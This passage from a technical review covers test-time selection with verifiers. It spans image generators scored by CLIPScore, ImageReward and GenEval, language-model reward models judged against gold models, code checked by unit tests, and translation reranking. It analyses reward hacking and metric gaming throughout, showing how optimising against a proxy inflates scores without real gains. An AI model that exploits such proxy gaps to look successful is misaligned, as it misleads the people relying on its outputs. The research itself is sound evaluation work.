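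In another experiment, they used a version of the generator Stable Diffusion XL that other researchers had fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between images. They replaced ImageReward in the ensemble with PickScore, a preference model trained on the same collection. PickScore rose from 22.54 to 23.54, whereas the fine-tuning itself had added only 0.15. But the experiment had no independent metric, because the generator, verifier and metric were all trained on the same choices. The gain is therefore little evidence that the images improved by any standard other than those people's preferences.

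### Why the ensemble gets the best grade

The Gaussian selection formula gives a way to estimate how strongly two scores agree about candidates for the same prompt. The gain in a score $X$ is proportional to its correlation $\rho$ with the verifier $V$, and that correlation is 1 when $X$ itself selects. Dividing one gain by the other therefore leaves the correlation between the two scores:

$$\rho_{XV}=\frac{\text{gain in }X\text{ when }V\text{ selects}}{\text{gain in }X\text{ when }X\text{ selects}}$$

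Every pair of scores yields two such estimates, because either score can be used to select samples. If the Gaussian assumptions hold, the two estimates should match. The next table gives these estimates for FLUX.1-dev and for Infinity-2B, a generator from *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* that builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. They are calculated from the published averages, and neither group of researchers reports them.

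| Pair of scores | FLUX.1-dev, 96 candidates | Infinity-2B, 195 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore and ImageReward | 0.27 and 0.41 | 0.25 and 0.35 |
| Aesthetic score and CLIPScore | −0.18 and −0.19 | −0.38 and −0.18 |
| Aesthetic score and ImageReward | 0.03 and 0.03 | −0.01 and −0.11 |

The estimates that depend on small changes in CLIPScore are rough. Rounding alone could put the 0.27 anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.36. Still, the results for the two generators are similar. The aesthetic score and CLIPScore disagree slightly, although both rely on CLIP's image features. Sharing these features doesn't ensure that the scores rise together, because CLIPScore takes account of the prompt and the aesthetic score ignores it.

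These correlations are enough to predict how the ensemble should perform. Suppose it added up the three scores after scaling each to a standard deviation of 1. Using the average of the two estimates for each pair, the sum has variance $3+2(0.34-0.18+0.03)\approx3.38$ and standard deviation 1.84. The three verifiers raised the Gemini grade by 1.75, 1.86 and 2.80 points when used alone, so the sum should raise it by

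$$\frac{1.75+1.86+2.80}{1.84}\approx3.5$$

The actual ensemble, which averages ranks, raised it by 3.9. The same calculation predicts an aesthetic score of 6.06 (measured: 6.06), a CLIPScore of 0.78 (measured: 0.77) and an ImageReward of 1.43 (measured: 1.41).

The ensemble's members are almost uncorrelated, and each selects for something that also raises Gemini's score. This can explain the ensemble's advantage on DrawBench without any special resistance to verifier hacking. Averaging weakens errors specific to one member but not errors that the members share with the grader, which could account for part of the 3.9 points.

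The calculation fits Infinity-2B less closely. With 390 candidates it predicts 6.50, 0.76 and 1.35 for the three scores, and the measured values were 6.53, 0.75 and 1.28. With 195 candidates it predicts an ImageReward of 1.33, well above the measured 1.16. That run may have scored low by chance, since the ensemble reached 1.21 with only 54 candidates.

### T2I-CompBench and the BLIP overlap

DrawBench covers many kinds of prompts and tests general image quality, while T2I-CompBench tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes, such as the right colors on the right objects. Ma and colleagues used the 1,800 validation prompts from T2I-CompBench and generated two final images per prompt, with a search budget equal to 64 candidates.

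| Verifier | Color | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Numeracy | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

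Selecting with the ensemble gives lower scores than selecting with ImageReward in every category here. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which contributes a third of the ranking and does not account for the prompt. Selecting by aesthetic score alone lowered scores in five of the six categories, most of all in texture. They conclude that the best verifier depends on the task.

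ImageReward's lead may also come from its similarity to the model that scores the benchmark. The benchmark measures color, shape and texture with BLIP-VQA, a version of BLIP that answers questions about pictures, and ImageReward is also a version of BLIP. If the original BLIP tended to mistake orange for red, both models could make the same mistake. ImageReward would then select orange cars for prompts about red ones, and BLIP-VQA would count them as correct. This explanation is inferred from how the models were built, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in these experiments. The overlap is wider in the category for complex prompts, where the score is a weighted average that includes both BLIP and CLIPScore.

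The spatial category is a partly independent check because the benchmark uses UniDet, an object detector, to locate the objects and compare their positions. ImageReward raised the spatial score by 30%, from 0.243 to 0.315, compared with 8% for color, 21% for shape and 17% for texture. An overlap with BLIP can't easily explain the spatial gain.

However, some of the spatial gain may be unrelated to how the objects are arranged. The aesthetic predictor raised the spatial score by 0.016 without any information about where the objects should be, possibly because it gives higher scores to images with clear subjects, which a detector finds more easily.

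Comparing ImageReward with CLIPScore weakly suggests inflation. CLIPScore achieved 77% of ImageReward's gain in the spatial category, but only 49% to 67% in the three categories that BLIP-VQA measures. Part of ImageReward's larger lead in those three may come from the network it shares with BLIP-VQA, or ImageReward may be better at recognizing attributes.

### Substituting one verifier for another

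*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* repeats the experiment on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark. The researchers had Infinity-2B generate 195 candidate images per prompt and changed only the verifier. They also added a version of LLaVA-OneVision that other researchers had tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. This seven-billion-parameter language model accepts images and isn't built on BLIP. Each column of the table shows the results with one verifier.

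| Category | None | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Ensemble | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spatial | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Numeracy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Complex | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

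ImageReward's spatial gain almost disappeared, with the score rising only from 0.26 to 0.27. LLaVA-OneVision reached 0.36 by selecting among 195 candidates, so better arrangements were available. The spatial gain had been the most independent evidence for ImageReward in the FLUX.1-dev experiment, and it did not carry over to a second generator, even with three times as many candidates. In the same study, the researchers raised Infinity-2B's sampling temperature to make its output more varied. ImageReward's results then improved in most categories but fell slightly in the spatial one, which the researchers attributed to its weakness at judging layouts.

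The results for color, shape and texture are more reassuring. LLaVA-OneVision, which is not a version of BLIP, achieved 78%, 87% and 85% of ImageReward's gains in these categories. If it shares few errors with BLIP-VQA, most of ImageReward's gain there must be real. But both models learned to answer questions about images, so they may make similar errors.

The remaining lead of 0.02 in each of the three categories could come from the overlap, but there is a simpler explanation. LLaVA-OneVision answers yes or no, which often leaves several candidates tied. When the researchers broke ties with ImageReward, color rose to 0.84 and texture to 0.75, equal to or better than ImageReward alone, and the spatial score stayed high at 0.35. A finer score may have been all that was missing. (The tie-breaker brings the BLIP network back in, so this doesn't rule out the overlap.)

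LLaVA-OneVision is also unusually slow for a verifier. It takes about 500 milliseconds per image, twenty times as long as ImageReward, while Infinity-2B takes about 800 milliseconds to generate the image. Counting only generation time would leave out more than a third of the total.

### More verifiers and harder search

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* extends the comparison to eight verifiers. Its generator, FlexTok, produces tokens that describe an image from its overall content down to its details. The paper uses beam search instead of best-of-N selection. At each step, the generator produces ten continuations of each of five partial images, and the search keeps the five continuations that the verifier scores highest. Because this selection is repeated during generation, beam search can reach scores that independent samples would almost never reach.

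Every verifier improved the output on average, and each did best on its own score. An ensemble of all eight usually came second on each score and had the best average rank. That rank is weak evidence for the ensemble because it is computed over the same scores the ensemble combines, which makes the ensemble nearly a metric oracle for it. On GenEval, a separate benchmark for objects, colors, counts and positions, the ensemble only tied with ImageReward.

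The researchers also measured the effect of searching harder. They selected by CLIPScore on 300 COCO captions and increased the number of points at which the verifier intervenes. CLIPScore values are multiplied by 100 here.

| Interventions per image | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.85 | 0.35 | 4.51 |
| 8 | 87.68 | 0.49 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 93.45 | 0.56 | 4.52 |
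| 64 | 98.33 | 0.60 | 4.49 |
| 128 | 104.15 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
| 256 | 111.48 | 0.43 | 4.41 |

CLIPScore rises with each increase in the number of interventions, but ImageReward rises only until 64 and then falls. At 256 interventions, the verifier has scored 12,800 partial images for a single picture. Theory predicts this divergence between the scores when a verifier's errors depend on how unusual a candidate is. Under moderate selection pressure, both scores reward better agreement with the prompt, but under heavy pressure the search finds images that only CLIP scores highly. ImageReward at 256 interventions is still higher than at two, so the search has lost only part of its earlier gain.

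With a second generator, Janus, the way a search reached a high CLIPScore affected the ImageReward of the resulting images. Janus produces its tokens patch by patch from the top left corner, so most of a partial image is blank. Beam search with 576 interventions gave a CLIPScore of 92.18 and an ImageReward of −0.19. A second search let Janus finish each candidate before the verifier scored it, and intervened only nine times. It gave almost the same CLIPScore, 92.27, but an ImageReward of 0.38. Scoring unfinished images probably steered the first search toward fragments that match the caption on their own but don't combine into a good image.

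In best-of-N selection, the verifier scores only finished images, so neither of these declines is direct evidence about it. Selecting from 96 or 195 whole images by CLIPScore raised ImageReward for both FLUX.1-dev and Infinity-2B. For Infinity-2B, ImageReward was 1.08 with 54 candidates, 1.13 with 195 and 1.09 with 390. The drop at 390 could be the start of a decline or noise.

### GenEval as oracle and as training target

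GenEval consists of 553 short prompts, such as one asking for a blue cup to the left of a pink table. Its evaluator runs an object detector on each generated image, checks the colors with CLIP, and applies fixed rules to decide whether the image is correct. A verifier can be close to this benchmark if it is the evaluator itself, copies the evaluator's rules, or learns from its decisions.

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* includes the first two cases. One verifier applies GenEval's rules but detects objects with Grounded SAM instead of GenEval's own detector. The other is the GenEval evaluator itself, used as a metric oracle. All numbers are percentages of correct images.

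| Verifier | Two objects | Counting | Position | Color of each object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 59 | 16 | 35 | 57 |
| Aesthetic score | 68 | 50 | 13 | 42 | 59 |
| Grounded SAM with GenEval's rules | 51 | 58 | 31 | 44 | 60 |
| CLIPScore | 72 | 63 | 20 | 41 | 63 |
| ImageReward | 81 | 71 | 27 | 41 | 67 |
| Ensemble | 74 | 74 | 17 | 47 | 67 |
| GenEval evaluator | 83 | 81 | 41 | 60 | 76 |

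The best proxies raised the score by 10 points, to 67, and the oracle raised it by 19, to 76. The oracle, which the researchers treat as an upper bound, bounds only the measured score. Some of the nine-point difference comes from correct images that the proxies failed to select and some from wrong images that the evaluator accepts by mistake, but the table doesn't show how much comes from each.

Grounded SAM applies nearly the same rules as the oracle, so the two verifiers would choose equally good images if both detectors were reliable. But the overall score is 60 with Grounded SAM and 76 with the oracle. Either Grounded SAM makes many mistakes of its own, as the drop in the two-object category suggests, or a fair part of the oracle's gain is specific to its detector, or both. Copying the benchmark's rules with a different detector helped less than using a general model of human preferences.

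Learning from the evaluator's decisions is more effective. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) propose a verifier called VHS (Verifier on Hidden States). Most verifiers have to convert a finished image back into features. VHS instead takes its input from inside the generator, SANA-Sprint, which makes an image in a single pass through a 20-layer network. A small language model receives the prompt and the activations of one of the earlier layers, and answers yes or no. The candidate's score is the probability of that answer, made negative if the answer is no, a rule taken from an earlier system, SANA-1.5.

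The training labels come from GenEval's own evaluator:

1. The researchers took a set of prompts from earlier work and generated 20 images for each, about 118,000 images in all.
2. A language model sorted the prompts into GenEval's six categories and wrote out which objects each image should contain.
3. The GenEval evaluator labeled every image as correct or incorrect.
4. The verifier learned to predict those labels.

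They trained two other verifiers by the same procedure, one on CLIP's features of the finished image and one on the generator's compressed version of that image. All three verifiers selected images for GenEval's prompts within equal time limits, and the GenEval evaluator scored the results. Without selection, SANA-Sprint's accuracy was 71.6%.

| Time limit | CLIP features | Compressed image | VHS |
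|---|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (best of 2) | 73.1% (best of 3) | 78.1% (best of 4) |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (best of 4) | 74.7% (best of 7) | 80.5% (best of 9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (best of 6) | 73.9% (best of 11) | 80.9% (best of 15) |

The advantage of VHS is speed. With four candidates each, the verifier with CLIP features was slightly more accurate, at 78.8% against 78.1%, but took twice as long. This is convincing as an engineering result because all three verifiers had the same target, so the comparison is fair.

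The rise from 71.6% to 80.9% is harder to interpret because Bucciarelli and colleagues check the selected images only with GenEval, whose evaluator also supplied VHS's training labels. If the detector regularly counted a cup and its reflection as two cups, VHS would learn to score such images as correct and select them for prompts about two cups, and GenEval would count them as correct too. In the Gaussian example with a shared error, the empty share of the gain grows with the shared variance, and training on the evaluator's labels makes that variance as large as the verifier's features allow.

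The verifier that worked on compressed images had the same kind of labels and gained only two or three points, so the labels alone don't guarantee a high score. Many of GenEval's decisions are also surely right, because a picture with one dog is easy to tell from a picture with none. The gain is probably part real improvement and part metric gaming, but these results don't show how much of each. Running a different detector on the selected images, or asking people to count the objects in a few hundred of them, would have given an estimate.

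### Other benchmarks and a human comparison

A later benchmark, GenEval 2, is meant to address benchmark drift, the tendency of a fixed automatic test to become less reliable as generators change. It has 800 prompts, some with many requirements. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) uses it to test best-of-32 selection with NVILA, a vision-language model, as the verifier. The main score is the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that each requirement in a prompt is met, so a single failure lowers it sharply.

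Selection raised this score from 34.2% to 41.6% for the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B, and from 31.3% to 38.3% for Qwen-Image on a subset of 240 prompts. Selecting for agreement with the prompt didn't reduce image quality as measured by Q-Align, a model that rates pictures without receiving the prompt. But on UniGenBench++, which has longer prompts in natural language, the same verifier raised accuracy only from 81.1% to 81.7%. The higher starting point left less room for improvement, but the difference still suggests that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to prompts in general.

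EPIC, Mun and colleagues' method, shows a larger contrast. It turns the prompt into a list of checkable requirements, such as three cups or a bowl to the right of a plate, and tests each image against the list with object detectors and similar tools. If an image fails a requirement, EPIC edits it or generates a new one. The list is much like the one GenEval 2 uses for grading, and on that benchmark EPIC reached 71.5%, more than twice the score without search. On UniGenBench++ it gained only 2.3 points.

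The EPIC evaluation also included human judgments, which are rare in this literature. Raters compared pairs of images generated from the DrawBench prompts, one by EPIC and one by another method, without knowing which was which. They saw 800 pairs across four competing methods, and each pair received three ratings for both visual quality and agreement with the prompt. EPIC's share of preferences, with ties split, was between 46.7% and 54.1% in every comparison, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One of the four competitors was generation without search. On the same prompts, EPIC had raised VQAScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the prompt, from 0.856 without search to 0.896.

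The study could have missed a small preference. Each competitor accounts for about 200 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points, depending on how often the three raters of a pair agree. The study also doesn't compare best-of-32 selection with unselected images, so it can't show whether people would see the gains that NVILA produced.

EPIC's gain on GenEval 2 may still reflect a real improvement. An audit by another language model found that EPIC's list of requirements was complete for 98% of the GenEval 2 prompts but only 74% of the DrawBench prompts. The method may work better on prompts that consist of objects, counts and positions, and people rating pictures for those prompts might have noticed the difference.

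## Language-model experiments checked against a stronger standard

Language-model researchers can often check a verifier against a clearly better judge, which most of the image experiments above lack. They let a weak verifier choose among N responses, then score the chosen response with the better judge, such as a much larger reward model, a longer set of tests or the known answer to a math problem. If the weak verifier's score keeps rising with N while the better judge's score stalls or falls, the difference is metric gaming, to the extent that the better judge can be trusted.

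### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues (the reward-model researchers, not the team behind AdvFD) set the pattern in 2022. Measuring a small decline at many values of N takes more human judgments than they could afford. They therefore took a reward model with six billion parameters, which had learned from human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model. The experiment had four steps:

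1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 labeled comparisons, a tenth of them reserved for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those preferences. These were the proxies.
4. A proxy chose the best of N new responses, and the gold model scored the winner.

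The gold score first rose with N and then fell. Measured from the average unselected response, it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{K_N}$$

where $K_N$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of best-of-N selection, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each proxy. Without the second term, the gold score would rise in a straight line with $d$, nearly as the Gaussian selection formula predicts. So $\beta$ measures how far the proxy departs from that harmless case.

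The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so the decline takes many samples. If the peak is at 100 samples, the formula predicts that a tenth of the gain is lost by about 1,400 samples and all of it by about five million. Moderately overshooting the best N therefore wastes computing but reduces the gain only slightly on average.

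The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then tested it with 60,000, so the later part of the curve was a real prediction. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which at high divergence rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

Larger proxies led to better gold scores, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the number of parameters. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, whereas repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

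A generator with six billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This suggests that the safe amount of selection depends mainly on the verifier, though this evidence comes from only two generators.

Gao and colleagues also trained the generator by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. This took far more divergence from the original generator than best-of-N selection did to raise the score on the stronger standard by the same amount, and also to reach the point where that score began to fall. Equal divergence therefore doesn't mean that different methods put equal pressure on the verifier. At equal proxy scores the two methods gave much more similar results, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak on the stronger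 standard.

### How much preference data a proxy needs

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of training-set size. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues looked for one with newer and larger models. Their gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. To evaluate the proxies, the researchers had another Qwen3 model write 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They let each proxy select from N of the responses to each prompt, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of N.

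This peak followed $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which is the form the paper's theorem predicts for a selector with limited data. The fits explained 97% to 99% of the variance (R²) when the gold model's labels were exact, and 95% to 96% when random noise changed about a third of them. Replacing best-of-N selection with a softer rule, which weights every response exponentially by its proxy score, did not change the pattern.

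These high values are weaker evidence for the exact formula than they seem. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an R² of 0.992 and plain $\log M$ had 0.990. The two functions have a correlation of about 0.999 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so results from ten trained proxies can hardly distinguish them. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, though the statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The data clearly exclude growth in proportion to $M$ (R² of 0.571) or to $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803). Returns to preference data diminish sharply under either logarithmic formula.

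The training sets grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, from two prompts in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts might do much worse. The peaks are a best case, because the researchers chose the best N for each proxy using the gold model's scores, which a user would not have.

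### What a learned gold model cannot show

A gold reward model has errors of its own. Suppose it overrates long answers. Proxies trained on its labels learn to overrate them too, so selection favors long answers and the gold score rises. In the notation of the Gaussian example, the gold score is $Q+S$ rather than $Q$, and the experiment counts the shared error $S$ as quality. It can detect only the mistakes that a proxy adds to those of the gold model. The gap between proxy score and human judgment could be considerably larger than the gap it measures. Using different model families for gold and proxy, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the proxy still learns the error from the gold model's labels.

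The decline is also somewhat uncertain, because the winner among 60,000 responses is an unusual text, and the gold model may be as unreliable on unusual texts as the proxy is. It could give a lower score to a response that people would like. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Both experiments are good evidence that selecting by an imperfect copy of a preference can eventually yield responses that satisfy the original preference less well, but much weaker evidence about the N at which people would notice the decline.

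### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Programs can be checked with unit tests, which don't have to be learned from preferences. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests for the same tasks. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied resampling, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes a verifier. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as the gold standard.

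Many programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also turned every number into an integer, which passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Other programs couldn't handle an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

Resampling until a program passes can't remove such false positives, because it discards only programs that fail. If 30% of samples are correct and pass, 10% are wrong and pass, and 60% fail, then the first sample to pass has a 75% chance (30/40) of being correct, however many samples failed before it.

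| Samples allowed | At least one sample is correct | Submitted answer is correct | Submitted answer is wrong | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% | 25% | 1% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If $a$ is the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all, then a random accepted candidate is correct with probability

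$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

where finding no accepted candidate counts as a failure. The second factor goes to 1 as N grows, and the first never changes. Only a better verifier, or a generator with fewer plausible mistakes, can raise the ceiling $a/s$.

### When wrong answers have a cost

In the table, wrong submissions increase along with right ones as N grows. Suppose a right submission scores 1 and a wrong one scores $-c$. The expected reward is then $(0.75-0.25c)(1-0.6^N)$. Sampling without limit is best if $c$ is below 3, and submitting nothing is best if $c$ is above 3. A single task with fixed rates therefore never has an intermediate best N.

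Stroebl and colleagues did find such an intermediate optimum, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval divides tasks into easy ones, which make up 58%, and hard ones. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. All correct programs pass the tests, but so do a quarter of the wrong ones, so a passing program is correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and only 37% of the time on hard ones. Nearly all easy tasks get a passing program within two attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where passing programs are usually wrong. The share of submitted programs that are correct therefore falls from 84% with one attempt to 72% with unlimited attempts. If submitting a wrong program does as much harm as submitting a correct one does good, a second attempt is still worthwhile but a third is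 not.

The measured curves have the same shape. With 200 programs per task, and a bug penalized at four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. Across settings it was often below 10, even though the calculation ignores the compute used. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of false positives rose only slowly, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain this difference. They also have no evidence about which penalty applies in practice, though it largely determines the best number of attempts.

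Weaker models produced more false positives among their passing programs. Even with unlimited attempts, some of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Using the original tests for both selection and evaluation would have made them a metric oracle and hidden this gap. The false positives were also less readable, following instructions about variable names, line length and comments less often than correct programs did.

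The extended tests are a strong but imperfect standard. Any bug they miss makes the true gap larger than the measured one. But some tasks are ambiguous about unusual inputs, so a program that stops with an error on an empty list may fail without being clearly wrong.

Iyengar reanalyzed the same programs and reports that the tests accept a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, and across 17 models this rate correlated almost perfectly with ability. Iyengar presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but it looks like the opposite of theirs because the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that the tests accept.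 Both results can hold because strong models make fewer mistakes, though their mistakes are harder to catch. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, those acceptance rates would make about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs wrong, and 3% of the strong one's.

For reward models, the same effect depended on how the acceptance threshold was calibrated. With one fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong math answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. Unit tests can't be adjusted this way because they have no threshold.

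### Coverage and the answer that the user gets

Much of the optimism about repeated sampling comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Coverage grew roughly as a power law in the number of samples, over several orders of magnitude.

Coverage is the accuracy that selection would reach with a ground-truth oracle, such as a proof checker. Without an oracle, some other verifier has to recognize the correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 samples will almost certainly cover it, but only about ten of them will be right and 9,990 will be wrong. A verifier that accepts every right answer and only 1% of the wrong ones would still pass about ten wrong answers for every right one.

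Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98% coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Accuracy stays near 43% when a majority vote selects the most frequent answer. Coverage also grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests. The model is right 27% of the time, so ten attempts would give 96% coverage if all problems were equally hard. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

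Yano and colleagues ran the corresponding test with real reward models. They used the 10,000 responses per problem from Brown and colleagues' data, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proof and programming. Six public reward models, all near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, scored every response. For each N, the researchers drew N of the 10,000 responses at random, kept the highest-scoring one and checked whether it was correct, repeating this 1,000 times.

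Coverage rose quickly with N, while the accuracy of the selected answer often rose more slowly, leveled off or fell. Accuracy fell particularly often with one reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Such declines fit the paper's theory of reward hacking, since the scores of wrong answers often varied more than those of right ones.

These results are stronger evidence of real decline than the gold-reward experiments because the final check is whether the answer is correct, not how another model scores it. The evidence is also narrower, since a math answer is right or wrong, whereas an image can be partly right, and an error in a picture's composition may matter less than one in a proof. The generators, which include Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are also old for 2026. Newer ones would change the numbers and might make the remaining wrong answers harder to detect.

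A verifier's quality can also depend on the subject. Iyengar shows that when a system submits the highest-scoring candidate, as image search does, its accuracy at large N approaches that of candidates at the very top of the score range. That can be higher or lower than the average among all acceptable candidates. Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, illustrates both cases. Selecting by Weaver gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

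### Judges with the same blind spots

Using several unreliable judges instead of one works well only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested whether they do, using verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, six or more of the eight would have accepted the same wrong answer in about 15% of cases. They did so for a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

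A majority vote reinforces whatever verdict most judges would give, even when it is wrong. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | up by 5% (from 50.7% to 53.4%) | down by 25% |
| Acceptance of correct answers | up by 3% (from 93.1% to 95.5%) | up by 7% |
| Accuracy of the submitted answer, 4 to 64 samples | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

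More verdicts lower the ceiling $a/s$ when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 when all answers were pooled. When the ceiling was computed separately for each problem, it fell for 61% of them, but its average hardly changed, so eight additional verdicts per answer had no overall benefit. On GPQA, the judges' errors varied enough that voting cancelled some of them.

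The ensembles of image verifiers have the same problem. The low correlations between the aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward don't rule it out, because scorers can rank most images differently and still all give high scores to an image of a hand with six fingers.

Generators share weaknesses as well. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing their samples added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five it would have added if the two models had failed independently.

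A verifier can also lower the solve rate by rejecting correct solutions, especially when N is small. In one test, a coding agent solved 32.5% of the real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified with one attempt. When a language model had to approve each solution at a threshold of 0.5, the rate dropped to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a correct solution that was rejected. A strict threshold helped only with about four or more attempts.

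Iyengar's method, SPLIT, therefore measures these errors on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding how many samples to draw and how many verdicts to request. In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The method needs correctness labels for those first tasks, and for images people would have to supply them.

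## Human ratings of translations chosen by a metric

Machine translation allows a more direct test for metric gaming than image generation does. Developers often have a model write several translations of a sentence, keep the one that a learned quality metric scores highest, and then evaluate the output with the same metric or a closely related one. The field also regularly pays people to rate translations, so researchers can compare the gain in the metric with the gain in human ratings. Loss of variety, which complicates the image experiments, hardly matters here because a reader needs only one translation.

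### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation researchers use three kinds of automatic metric:

- Lexical metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with a human translation, called the reference.
- Learned metrics, such as COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks trained to predict people's ratings. They also need a reference.
- Quality estimators, such as COMET-QE and CometKiwi, are similar networks that need only the source sentence and the translation.

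A quality estimator can serve directly as the verifier in best-of-N selection, which translation researchers call reranking. COMET and BLEURT can't, because no reference exists for a new text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding solves this by using the candidates as references for one another. It returns

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y_i,y_j)$$

where $u(y_i,y_j)$ is the metric's score for candidate $y_i$ when $y_j$ is the reference. Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms*, describe this as a table of scores in which the row with the highest average wins. Here is such a table with three candidates and made-up scores.

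| Candidate | Scored against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
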